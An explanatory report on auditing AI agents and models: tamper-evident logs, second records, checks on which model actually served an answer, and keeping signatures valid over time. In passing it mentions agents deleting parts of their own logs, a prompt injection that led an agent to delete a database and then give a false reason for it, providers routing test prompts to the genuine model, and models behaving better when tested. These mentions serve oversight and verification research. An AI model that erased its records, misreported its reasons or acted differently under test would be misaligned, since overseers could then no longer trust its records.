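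Gaps also occur without any interference. SWE-agent, a harness widely used in research, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, it rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. Every record looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the harness.

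Zhao proves that better cryptography can't reveal an action that was left out of the log. Suppose an agent sent two emails in March, both with permission. If it had also sent a third without permission and not logged it, the log would be identical, including its hashes, signatures and checkpoints, so no test of the log can distinguish the two cases. The proof assumes that the audited company writes all the records, so the solution is to have someone else write one too.

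Dai and colleagues tested this remedy. Their second record captured everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the programs that ran. They compared it with the harness's own record in both directions to find omissions and inventions. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Careful reading was much less effective. One AI model spotted 49% of the altered records in another set and wrongly suspected 5% of the genuine ones. Human readers, by majority vote, spotted 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

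The second writer has to be independent of the company that runs the agent. If that company controls both records, it can leave the same email out of both. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest routing tool calls through a gateway whose hardware provides attestation. An outsider could then confirm that it was running the published software, which would make the gateway harder to bypass.

### Estimating what several incomplete logs missed

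Sometimes no single record covers everything, but several partial ones overlap. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, borrows a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The first log caught 48 of the 60 actions in the second, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all actions, there were:

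```
80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 actions
```

The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

Theodoro tested a more elaborate version by replaying recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that collected the logs. The estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 planned runs had failed integrity checks. If those count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%, and the test no longer shows that the method met its target.

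The method assumes that every kind of action is equally likely to be missing from the log. In a simulation, Theodoro made losses a fifth more likely for actions that left no trace in the final state of the system. The estimated range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, and nothing in the result showed that it was unreliable. The method may help when crashes or lost connections remove entries, but it is a poor defence against somebody who chooses which actions to hide. This is a realistic concern, since agents in research cited by Theodoro deleted parts of their own records, sometimes without being asked.

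### Entries that were false or misleading from the start

The approval field is particularly suspect because the agent's own software often fills it in. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a firm says that a person approves every email in which its agent sends an attachment outside the firm. The agent's log records that a user confirmed one such email in the chat window, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues the actual permissions, has no permission for that email.

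If the server's log is complete, this single email disproves the firm's claim, even if the agent's log is intact. Zhao argues that if the server's log for that hour is missing, an auditor should answer "undecidable" rather than accuse the firm. Proving the claim is much harder than disproving it, because it requires a matching permission for every email and evidence that no email is missing.

A signed log can prove that a model produced its stated reasoning at a particular time, but not that the reasoning describes what caused the action. For example, an agent might write that it deleted the customer database because it thought the database was an old test copy, when an instruction hidden in a document had actually led it to do so. An investigator can test the explanation by checking which documents the agent had read, or by running the agent again without the suspicious one.

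Bindschaedler and colleagues leave a model's reasoning out of their records because, they argue, its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and model providers may forbid customers to log it. Omitting the reasoning keeps doubtful explanations from being mistaken for proof, but it also discards clues. A written plan to evade a safety rule would be a valuable lead for investigators, even if the model's other explanations were unreliable.

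### What signed agent records cost

Researchers published several designs for signed agent records in 2026, mostly built from existing techniques. *Right to History* (2026) applies the Certificate Transparency design to an agent's actions on a computer. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole session with a signature and a trusted timestamp. *Mandato* (2026) checks each action against a signed mandate that sets out what the agent may do, and records the decision. It is meant to use officially recognised timestamps, which EU law presumes accurate unless someone shows otherwise.

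Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their system took a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Most of the tests used artificial events, but five short records from a real coding agent showed the same pattern.

For every 100 events, the system publishes a root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. At assumed prices, this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one event per second, an intruder would have at most about 100 seconds of unpublished history to rewrite. The researchers accept that a company doesn't need a blockchain if everyone involved already trusts the same log or timestamp service.

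They also altered a log of 10,000 events in ten places and recorded how often each version of the system noticed:

| Alteration | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle tree | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second, conflicting log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

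The hash chain missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The researchers designed both the attacks and the defence, so these figures mainly confirm that the software works as intended. Once an intruder controls the machine, new entries may be false, and the system can protect only those written before the break-in.

Tamper-evident logs cost so little that expense is a weak reason to keep ordinary log files instead. It is harder to find a second writer for the log and to persuade someone outside the company to check it.

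### Standards for logs

SCITT is an IETF project for publishing signed statements about software and other products in tamper-evident logs. It isn't specific to AI, but a testing laboratory could use it to register a report on an AI system, which would prevent the laboratory from later replacing the report without detection.

SCITT's main design became a proposed internet standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, editors were preparing a second document for publication, which covers how programs communicate with such logs. The IETF's steering group was due on 17 December to consider a third, which covers one format for receipts.

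The international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). Zhao notes that it entered a further approval stage on 28 August. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its May draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), has clauses on how to choose which events to log, how long to keep the records and how to protect them. The European standard was still awaiting approval at the end of September.

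AIMS is more explicit about tampering. Zhao quotes its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". But AIMS is an unfinished draft that creates no legal duty, and the rule doesn't solve the problem of missing entries.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act lists what the logs must contain at a minimum, including when each use began and ended, which database the system searched and who verified the results.

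Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months may be too short for harm that emerges slowly, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants for years. A company can keep old checkpoints indefinitely at almost no cost, but it can't use them to restore deleted entries.

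None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act has no separate category for agents. Uuk reports that the European Commission considers an agent subject to the high-risk rules if its use or product makes it high-risk.

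Article 12 doesn't require tamper evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that it requires automatic recording but no cryptographic protection, so a company could apparently satisfy it with an ordinary log file. Zhao mainly criticizes the article for not specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Zhao proposes guidance that every operator should name a second writer for each type of consequential action, such as a mail server for emails, and routinely compare the two records. For the deleted customer database, the second record could be the database's own log, provided the agent couldn't delete that too.

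## Can an outsider confirm which model was tested or run?

LMArena is a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on it, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the votes were for a variant tuned for conversation, not the model Meta had released for download.

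The heise online headline *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* is harsher than the facts in the article. LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But Meta did not state that the score didn't apply to the downloadable version.

LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to the leaderboard and began updating its policies. According to The Decoder (2025), the variant's answers in these comparisons were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AiNews reported that the public version then ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

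Users noticed the difference because they could run the public version themselves. Nobody outside the company can do that with a closed model, so a safety tester can't easily tell whether customers get the model that passed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high or cutting the time a model spends reasoning.

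### Signing a model's files

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often billions of them, stored in a set of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains how developers sign them. A program hashes every file and lists each file's path next to its hash, and the developer signs the list:

```
settings file      hash 1
weights, part 1    hash 2
weights, part 2    hash 3

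signature = Sign(developer's secret key, list)
```

Someone who downloads the model hashes the files again, compares the results with the list and checks the signature.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It handles models of any size and format, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025). Developers can sign with their own keys, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that Sigstore users check a signature against the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that vouches for it.

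Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle, a site where people share models and data, to build signing into the publishing process.

Signing could connect a safety test to a downloadable model. The laboratory that reported 31 failures in 400 tests could include the hash of the model's file list in its signed report. Anyone with a copy of the model could then confirm that it was the one tested.

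Google (2025) says model signing is meant to let users verify that an application's model "is exactly the model that was created by the developers". Only people who have the model's files can make this check. Customers who use a model over the internet receive only its answers and have no files to hash, so a provider could sign one model and serve another. The provider could sign a receipt for every answer, but Song objects that such a receipt is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Even users with the files have to trust the signer, who may have signed a model with a hidden flaw.

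### Comparing answers from two services

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test that requires only answers from the service and from a reference copy of the model. The tester sends the same prompts to both many times. Software then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. If the service runs the reference model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble one another.

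Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. An answer from the service and one from the reference match at only 8:

```
distance = 12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8
```

Two copies of the same model would give a distance close to zero, but rarely exactly zero, because their word choice is partly random. The software can estimate how large a distance chance can produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the distance each time. The researchers set the test to raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons.

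The trial used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and an average of ten answers to each. The test caught a median of 77.4% of cases in which the answers were watermarked or the model was quantized, a common way to cut costs by storing the weights less precisely. It detected every swap between different models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, which it caught about three-quarters of the time. It also detected a short round of extra training more than half the time, which matters for cases like Meta's customised variant.

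In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would have flagged one or two services even if all 31 had matched the published weights, so most of the 11 differences were probably real.

A difference doesn't prove fraud, since a provider may have made a configuration mistake or added a watermark. Marking laws could make such harmless differences more common. SynthID-Text, for example, makes repeated answers to the same question more alike, and this test measures similarity between answers.

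*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. The test flagged one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful.

One reason is that a service may swap in another model for only some requests. The expected distance is proportional to the square of the share of answers that come from the other model. If the service in the earlier example swapped models for 10% of requests, the distance would fall from 8 to 0.08, and the tester would need far more answers to detect the swap. A provider that recognised the test prompts could also send only those to the genuine model. Testers therefore need prompts that look like ordinary use and that the provider hasn't seen.

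They also need a reference they can trust. For a closed model, the reference answers usually come from the developer's own service, so the test can expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that gives everyone the wrong model. A safety tester can partly get around this by saving the answers from an evaluation and repeating the prompts months later. A difference would show that something had changed, though the cause could be a routine software update.

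### Running the test inside a protected processor

Like secure cameras, some server processors have an enclave and can attest to the software running in it. A server's enclave can run a whole program in encrypted memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model when its developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the questions:

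1. The enclave starts and creates a fresh pair of keys. Its attestation covers the public key and a hash of the software, which both sides compare with the published code.
2. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the tests, so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the tests and releases one overall result. A new attestation ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and goes into a public log.
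4. Later, a customer sends an encrypted question to an enclave that serves the model. The enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one, then returns the answer with an attestation linking it to the model, the question and the audit result.

The researchers suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to prove that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit.

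Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU). It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. According to the paper's detailed results, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that figure is for the same kind of processor without an enclave. The researchers expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

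Limited memory also forced them to compress the weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU. The enclave can attest that it made the compressed model from the original, and the researchers argue that a developer can therefore deploy the original based on the compressed model's audit. That seems too lenient for a safety test, because compression may change how a model responds to dangerous requests as well as how much it knows.

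Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers and choose which attestation to believe, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the questions.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke protections of this kind in Intel and AMD processors. The chipmakers replied that they had not designed the products to withstand such attacks. This is a serious limitation when an AI company under audit runs its own data centre, because the company has physical access to the machines.

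Outsiders also have to trust the test questions. An attestation can prove that a model scored 98% on a particular set, but not that the set covered the dangerous cases. It also can't show whether a model detects a test and behaves better during it, because the weights and their hash don't change.

### Proving an answer with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. A language model's provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. The provider can then prove that an answer was computed from the prompt and those weights. The person checking doesn't need the weights or any special hardware.

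Checking can take much less work than repeating the calculation. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, build on a method called Freivalds' algorithm, which tests a claimed product with random numbers. Suppose a server claims that A times B equals C:

```
A = 2 1     B = 1 0     C =  4  5
    3 4         2 5         11 21
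```

The checker picks two random numbers, 3 and 2. It adds three times the first row of A to twice the second row, which gives (12, 11), and multiplies this by B to get (34, 55). The same combination of C's rows gives (34, 57). These don't match, so C is wrong, and its last entry should be 20. For tables with thousands of rows, the check takes a tiny fraction of the work of a full multiplication, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass if the random numbers come from a large enough range.

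Merbaum and colleagues use a faster variant for open models, which requires public weights. The server does the large multiplications, while the customer's computer checks them and handles the remaining steps. A laptop without a separate graphics card could generate 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model, with almost no extra work for the server. Zero-knowledge systems also use random checks, but on committed numbers that the checker never sees, so their proofs take much more computation to produce.

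The largest model with a practical proof of this kind is Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the leaderboard case. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that can prove its answers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

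- The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a GPU made for data centres.
- A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds.
- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

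Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

The speed of 110 tokens per second counts all the text the model processes, including the prompt, not just the reply. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random draws that models normally use to choose words, and a reply that somebody cut short passes as a shorter reply. Solberg developed a competing system, but others can check these specific claims against FlashProve's published code.

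Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every generated token, the random draws and the point where the reply stops. It costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. However, it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg compares both systems with zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system from 2024:

| System | Largest model | Time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
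|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 16 billion used per token | 223 seconds for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | no |

The systems ran on different GPUs and prove different things, so the times are only a rough guide.

A regulator could demand proofs for a random sample of answers rather than for every one. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, and the regulator demands proofs for 300 past requests chosen at random. If each proof reliably exposed a substitution, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At FlashProve's measured speed, one GPU could produce 300 proofs of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes. The provider would have to record all its answers beforehand in a way that it couldn't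 secretly change, such as in a tamper-evident log. Otherwise, it could replace the suspicious answers after learning which ones the regulator had chosen.

Other researchers make individual proofs faster by checking only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the values produced inside the model and then reveals a selected path through them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. However, a single check gives less certainty, and the provider has to reveal some of the weights.

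### The version that gets proved

Commercial services calculate with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests handled at once. FlashProve and Sable generate proofs for an integer version of the model, in which every rounding step is fixed. The two versions sometimes produce different words. According to Solberg, the most likely next token in FlashProve's version differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's main test model the figure was 13.7%, though the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by only 1.4 percentage points.

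Song argues that an honest provider could therefore fail to prove an answer that its normal service gave. The provider can avoid this by serving the integer version to customers, as Solberg proposes, but then safety testers need to test that version too.

Song, an independent researcher unconnected with Anthropic's project, would rather prove which calculation ran. FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the calculation and allows for small rounding differences. It also commits the provider to the model's hidden instructions and rules for choosing words, which matter because the same weights can behave differently under different instructions. Under the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the committed computation and still pass. Stricter settings require more samples and make the proofs slower. Song's prototype needed about 450 seconds of GPU time to produce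 a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker, but people still have to trust the cryptography and the software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The published commitment also has to belong to the model that the safety testers examined. The testers can make sure of this by demanding proofs against the same commitment during their tests.

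### What is available for frontier models

Some developers already sign the models they publish, but signatures don't help customers of closed models, who never receive the files. Statistical tests are now cheap enough for anyone to run on a commercial service, and are best at finding large, consistent differences.

Some commercial AI services use hardware attestation. Apple, for example, publishes the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers so that outsiders can inspect it, and its devices check a server's attestation before sending it data. This protects users' privacy but doesn't link an answer to an independent safety test. Schnabl and colleagues' system does make that link, but it is still a prototype with a small open model.

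Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress" and acknowledges that a user today cannot check which model produced a response. Evaluators of a closed frontier model therefore still rely largely on the developer's assurance that the version they tested is the one customers will get.

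## Will signatures made today still be checkable years from now?

An inquiry into an AI system may begin years after the tests and recordings it depends on. By then, the certificate behind a signature may have expired, or someone may have learned to forge signatures of that kind. Both problems have well-understood remedies, but people have to apply them while the signature is still good.

### An unchanged image that stopped validating

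The Arizona Secretary of State's office piloted Content Credentials. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, an image from the pilot validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in both the Content Authenticity Initiative's validator and Adobe's, although the file had not changed. They attribute failures like this partly to expired certificates, and say some signed files have become unverifiable within months.

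Many records have to remain checkable for longer than 12 months. US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months, political advertisements for two years and some financial records for 25 months. If the signature on an election record stopped validating after 12 months, nobody could check it for the last ten months of the retention period.

Certificates routinely expire, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. But a validator has to establish whether the certificate was in force when the signer used it. Suppose a certificate runs from 1 March 2026 to 1 March 2027. An official uses it to sign a photograph of a ballot-counting machine on 10 December 2026, and a court checks the photograph in 2028. Without a trusted timestamp, the validator can only compare the certificate's dates with the current date, so it rejects the photograph. With a timestamp from 10 December 2026,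 it can confirm that the certificate was still in force and accept the photograph. Signers may not realise that if they leave out the optional timestamp, the credential will stop validating when the certificate expires.

A timestamp may not help if the validator has since dropped the issuer from its trust list, or if the server that reported revocations has shut down. An archive can prepare for both by validating each file on arrival and storing the result with the certificates, revocation records and trust list it used.

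### The problems behind C2PA's signatures

Signatures can also fail because of the mathematics. docs.rs' *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, a page of software documentation, lists seven signature algorithms that version 1.0 of the C2PA standard allowed. Three of them (PS256, PS384 and PS512) are forms of RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. A toy version shows the connection:

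```
public key: 33 and 3        secret key: 7

sign a hash of 5:      5^7  = 78,125   remainder after dividing by 33: 14
check signature 14:    14^3 =  2,744   remainder after dividing by 33: 5
```

The check gives back the hash, 5, so the signature is valid. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret key. They subtract 1 from each factor and multiply the results, 2 and 10, to get 20. The secret key is 7, the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and then divided by 20. Real keys usually replace 33 with a number of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits.

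The other four algorithms (ES256, ES384, ES512 and Ed25519) use elliptic curves. The signer takes a publicly known point on a curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times, using a special rule for addition. Computing the end point is quick, but recovering the secret number from the two points is extremely hard. Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys, often 256 bits.

### What a quantum computer would break

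In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would solve both problems quickly on a large enough quantum computer. Nobody has built such a computer, but anyone who had one could forge signatures made with any of the seven algorithms.

Quantum computers would weaken hashes much less than signatures. Finding a second file with the same 256-bit hash as a given file would take about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best general quantum method, compared with 2²⁵⁶ on an ordinary computer, and even 2¹²⁸ steps is far beyond what is feasible. The hashes in a tamper-evident log would therefore remain sound even if someone could forge the signature on its root.

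NIST, the US standards agency, has published replacement signature methods that should resist quantum computers. One, ML-DSA, bases its security on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Another, SLH-DSA, relies only on hashes. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ES256. The difference hardly matters in a photograph of several megabytes, but it would add up in a log where each short entry is signed separately.

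Governments worry most that quantum computers will expose secrets. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, warns that adversaries may collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. Signatures face a different danger, because anyone who can forge an old signer's signature in 2035 can put any date on it.

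### Migration dates

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the order gives US federal agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 to move them to post-quantum signatures, and until 2035 to finish the whole migration. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 as the deadline for the entire federal transition, but the staged version is probably right, because it matches NIST's timetable.

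NIST published that timetable in October in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, which means that organisations may still use them but accept a risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). NIST will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). These dates may change, because NIST said on 3 December that it would soon release a more aggressive timetable (Johnson, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, 2026).

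Some deadlines are much closer. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that Google plans to finish its own migration to them in 2029. For systems that can't be replaced yet, the National Security Agency (NSA) suggests stopgaps such as 3,072-bit RSA.

None of this binds C2PA, which is a private standard. *Cryptographic library support*, on docs.rs, shows that as of May 2026, version 0.82.1 of an open-source C2PA toolkit still offered only the original seven algorithms for signing. Adding a new algorithm to the toolkit would be easier than deploying it, because camera makers would have to update or replace their devices and every validator would have to recognise the new signatures. During the changeover, a device could sign each file with both an old and a new algorithm, so a forger would have to break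 both.

The W3C CCG, a community group at the web's main standards body, has drafted a specification for using ML-DSA to sign digital credentials, a related format used for documents such as electronic diplomas.

The logs behind website certificates are also changing. The original Certificate Transparency standard allows logs to sign only with RSA or the P-256 elliptic curve. Browser makers plan to use Merkle Tree Certificates, in which an issuer puts many certificates into a tree and signs the root. Instead of several large post-quantum signatures, a website can then send a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. Google expects these certificates to be available early in 2027 (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026).

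According to the same notice, Chrome will stop trusting website certificate issuers that use P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Johnson notes that Google gave no explanation. The change doesn't affect C2PA's separate trust list.

### What AI companies have found in cryptography

AI models have become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in cryptography themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and a second attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

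Outsiders could easily check the HAWK result. Matthew Green notes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A result is harder to check if it speeds up an attack that still takes too long to run. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Green thinks AI became good at this work at about the best possible time, because cryptographers are still choosing and testing the new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026).

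On 30 November, Anthropic published work on lattices that slightly reduced confidence in the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM. Johnson writes that exploiting the work would almost certainly require a quantum computer and nearly unimaginable computing power. NIST (2026) assessed the research and said it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. The result is still a reason to prefer systems that can change algorithms easily, and SLH-DSA is an alternative that doesn't depend on lattices.

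Other findings remain secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) posted a statement on its website. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the published lattice work. Both companies plan to migrate their systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

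Neither statement names an algorithm or says how much easier an attack has become. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The official statements therefore don't show whether the findings affect any of C2PA's seven algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticises NIST for saying nothing about the private discoveries and warns that panic could lead to a rushed and disruptive migration.

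*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit later work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. It adds that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The joint statement announces no pause and argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, though the companies have restricted access to their findings and are adding safeguards to their models.

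### Why a faster way to solve 3-SAT doesn't break signatures

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithms' running time grows more slowly.

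RSA never depended on the hypothesis, even though anyone can rewrite a factoring problem as a 3-SAT puzzle. Mathematicians have known since the early 1980s how to factor numbers in less than exponential time, which is one reason RSA keys are so long.

The rewriting also makes the problem much bigger. Multiplying two 1,024-bit numbers by the ordinary method takes about a million one-bit multiplications, and the puzzle needs at least one variable for each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new algorithm takes 2^√n steps for n variables:

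```
n = 1,000,000 variables, so √n = 1,000

through 3-SAT:       about 2^1000 steps
factoring directly:  about 2^112 steps
```

Going through 3-SAT would be far slower than the known direct method, even though 2^√n grows much more slowly than an exponential. For elliptic curves, the puzzle would be even larger. A fast enough 3-SAT algorithm would break all of these signatures, including the post-quantum ones. But no one knows whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size, which is the P versus NP question.

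### A report signed before a break

Suppose that on 10 December 2026 the testing laboratory in the earlier example signs its report of 31 failures in 400 safety tests. In 2031, researchers publish a practical way to forge signatures made with the laboratory's algorithm. In 2033, a court receives the report and another version with 11 failures, and both have signatures that pass the check.

| What accompanies the signature | What the court can conclude in 2033 |
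|---|---|
| Nothing | Either version could be a forgery from after the break |
| A timestamp from 2026 that is itself still secure | The laboratory's signature existed before the forging method was published |
| A place in a log whose 2026 checkpoint outsiders kept | The same |

If the version with 31 failures has a secure 2026 timestamp and the other has none, the court has good reason to believe the first. Someone who forges the laboratory's signature in 2033 still can't get an honest time service to issue a timestamp for 2026. Without dated evidence, the court has no more reason to believe the genuine report than the forgery.

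The timestamp is also a signature, so if the time service used the same broken algorithm as the laboratory, the forger can fabricate a 2026 timestamp as well. A log avoids this problem if a regulator saved the checkpoint in 2026, because the regulator can compare hashes with its own copy instead of relying on the log's signature. The timestamping company Surety applied the same idea in 1995, when it began printing hashes in *The New York Times*. Changing a printed hash would mean altering every surviving copy of the newspaper.

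Somebody may also have used the forging method in secret before 2031, so a report dated 2026 is safer than one dated 2030. A court would want to know when the attack first became possible. Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons to withhold their discovery dates while others migrate, but if any of their findings allowed forged signatures, courts would eventually need those dates.

### Renewing a timestamp

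An archive can keep a timestamp trustworthy by adding a new one, signed with a stronger algorithm, before the old one fails. In the example, an archive that holds the laboratory's report might do this in 2029:

```
2026:  T1 = Sign(old algorithm, H(report + lab's signature) + date)
2029:  T2 = Sign(new algorithm, H(report + lab's signature + T1) + date)
```

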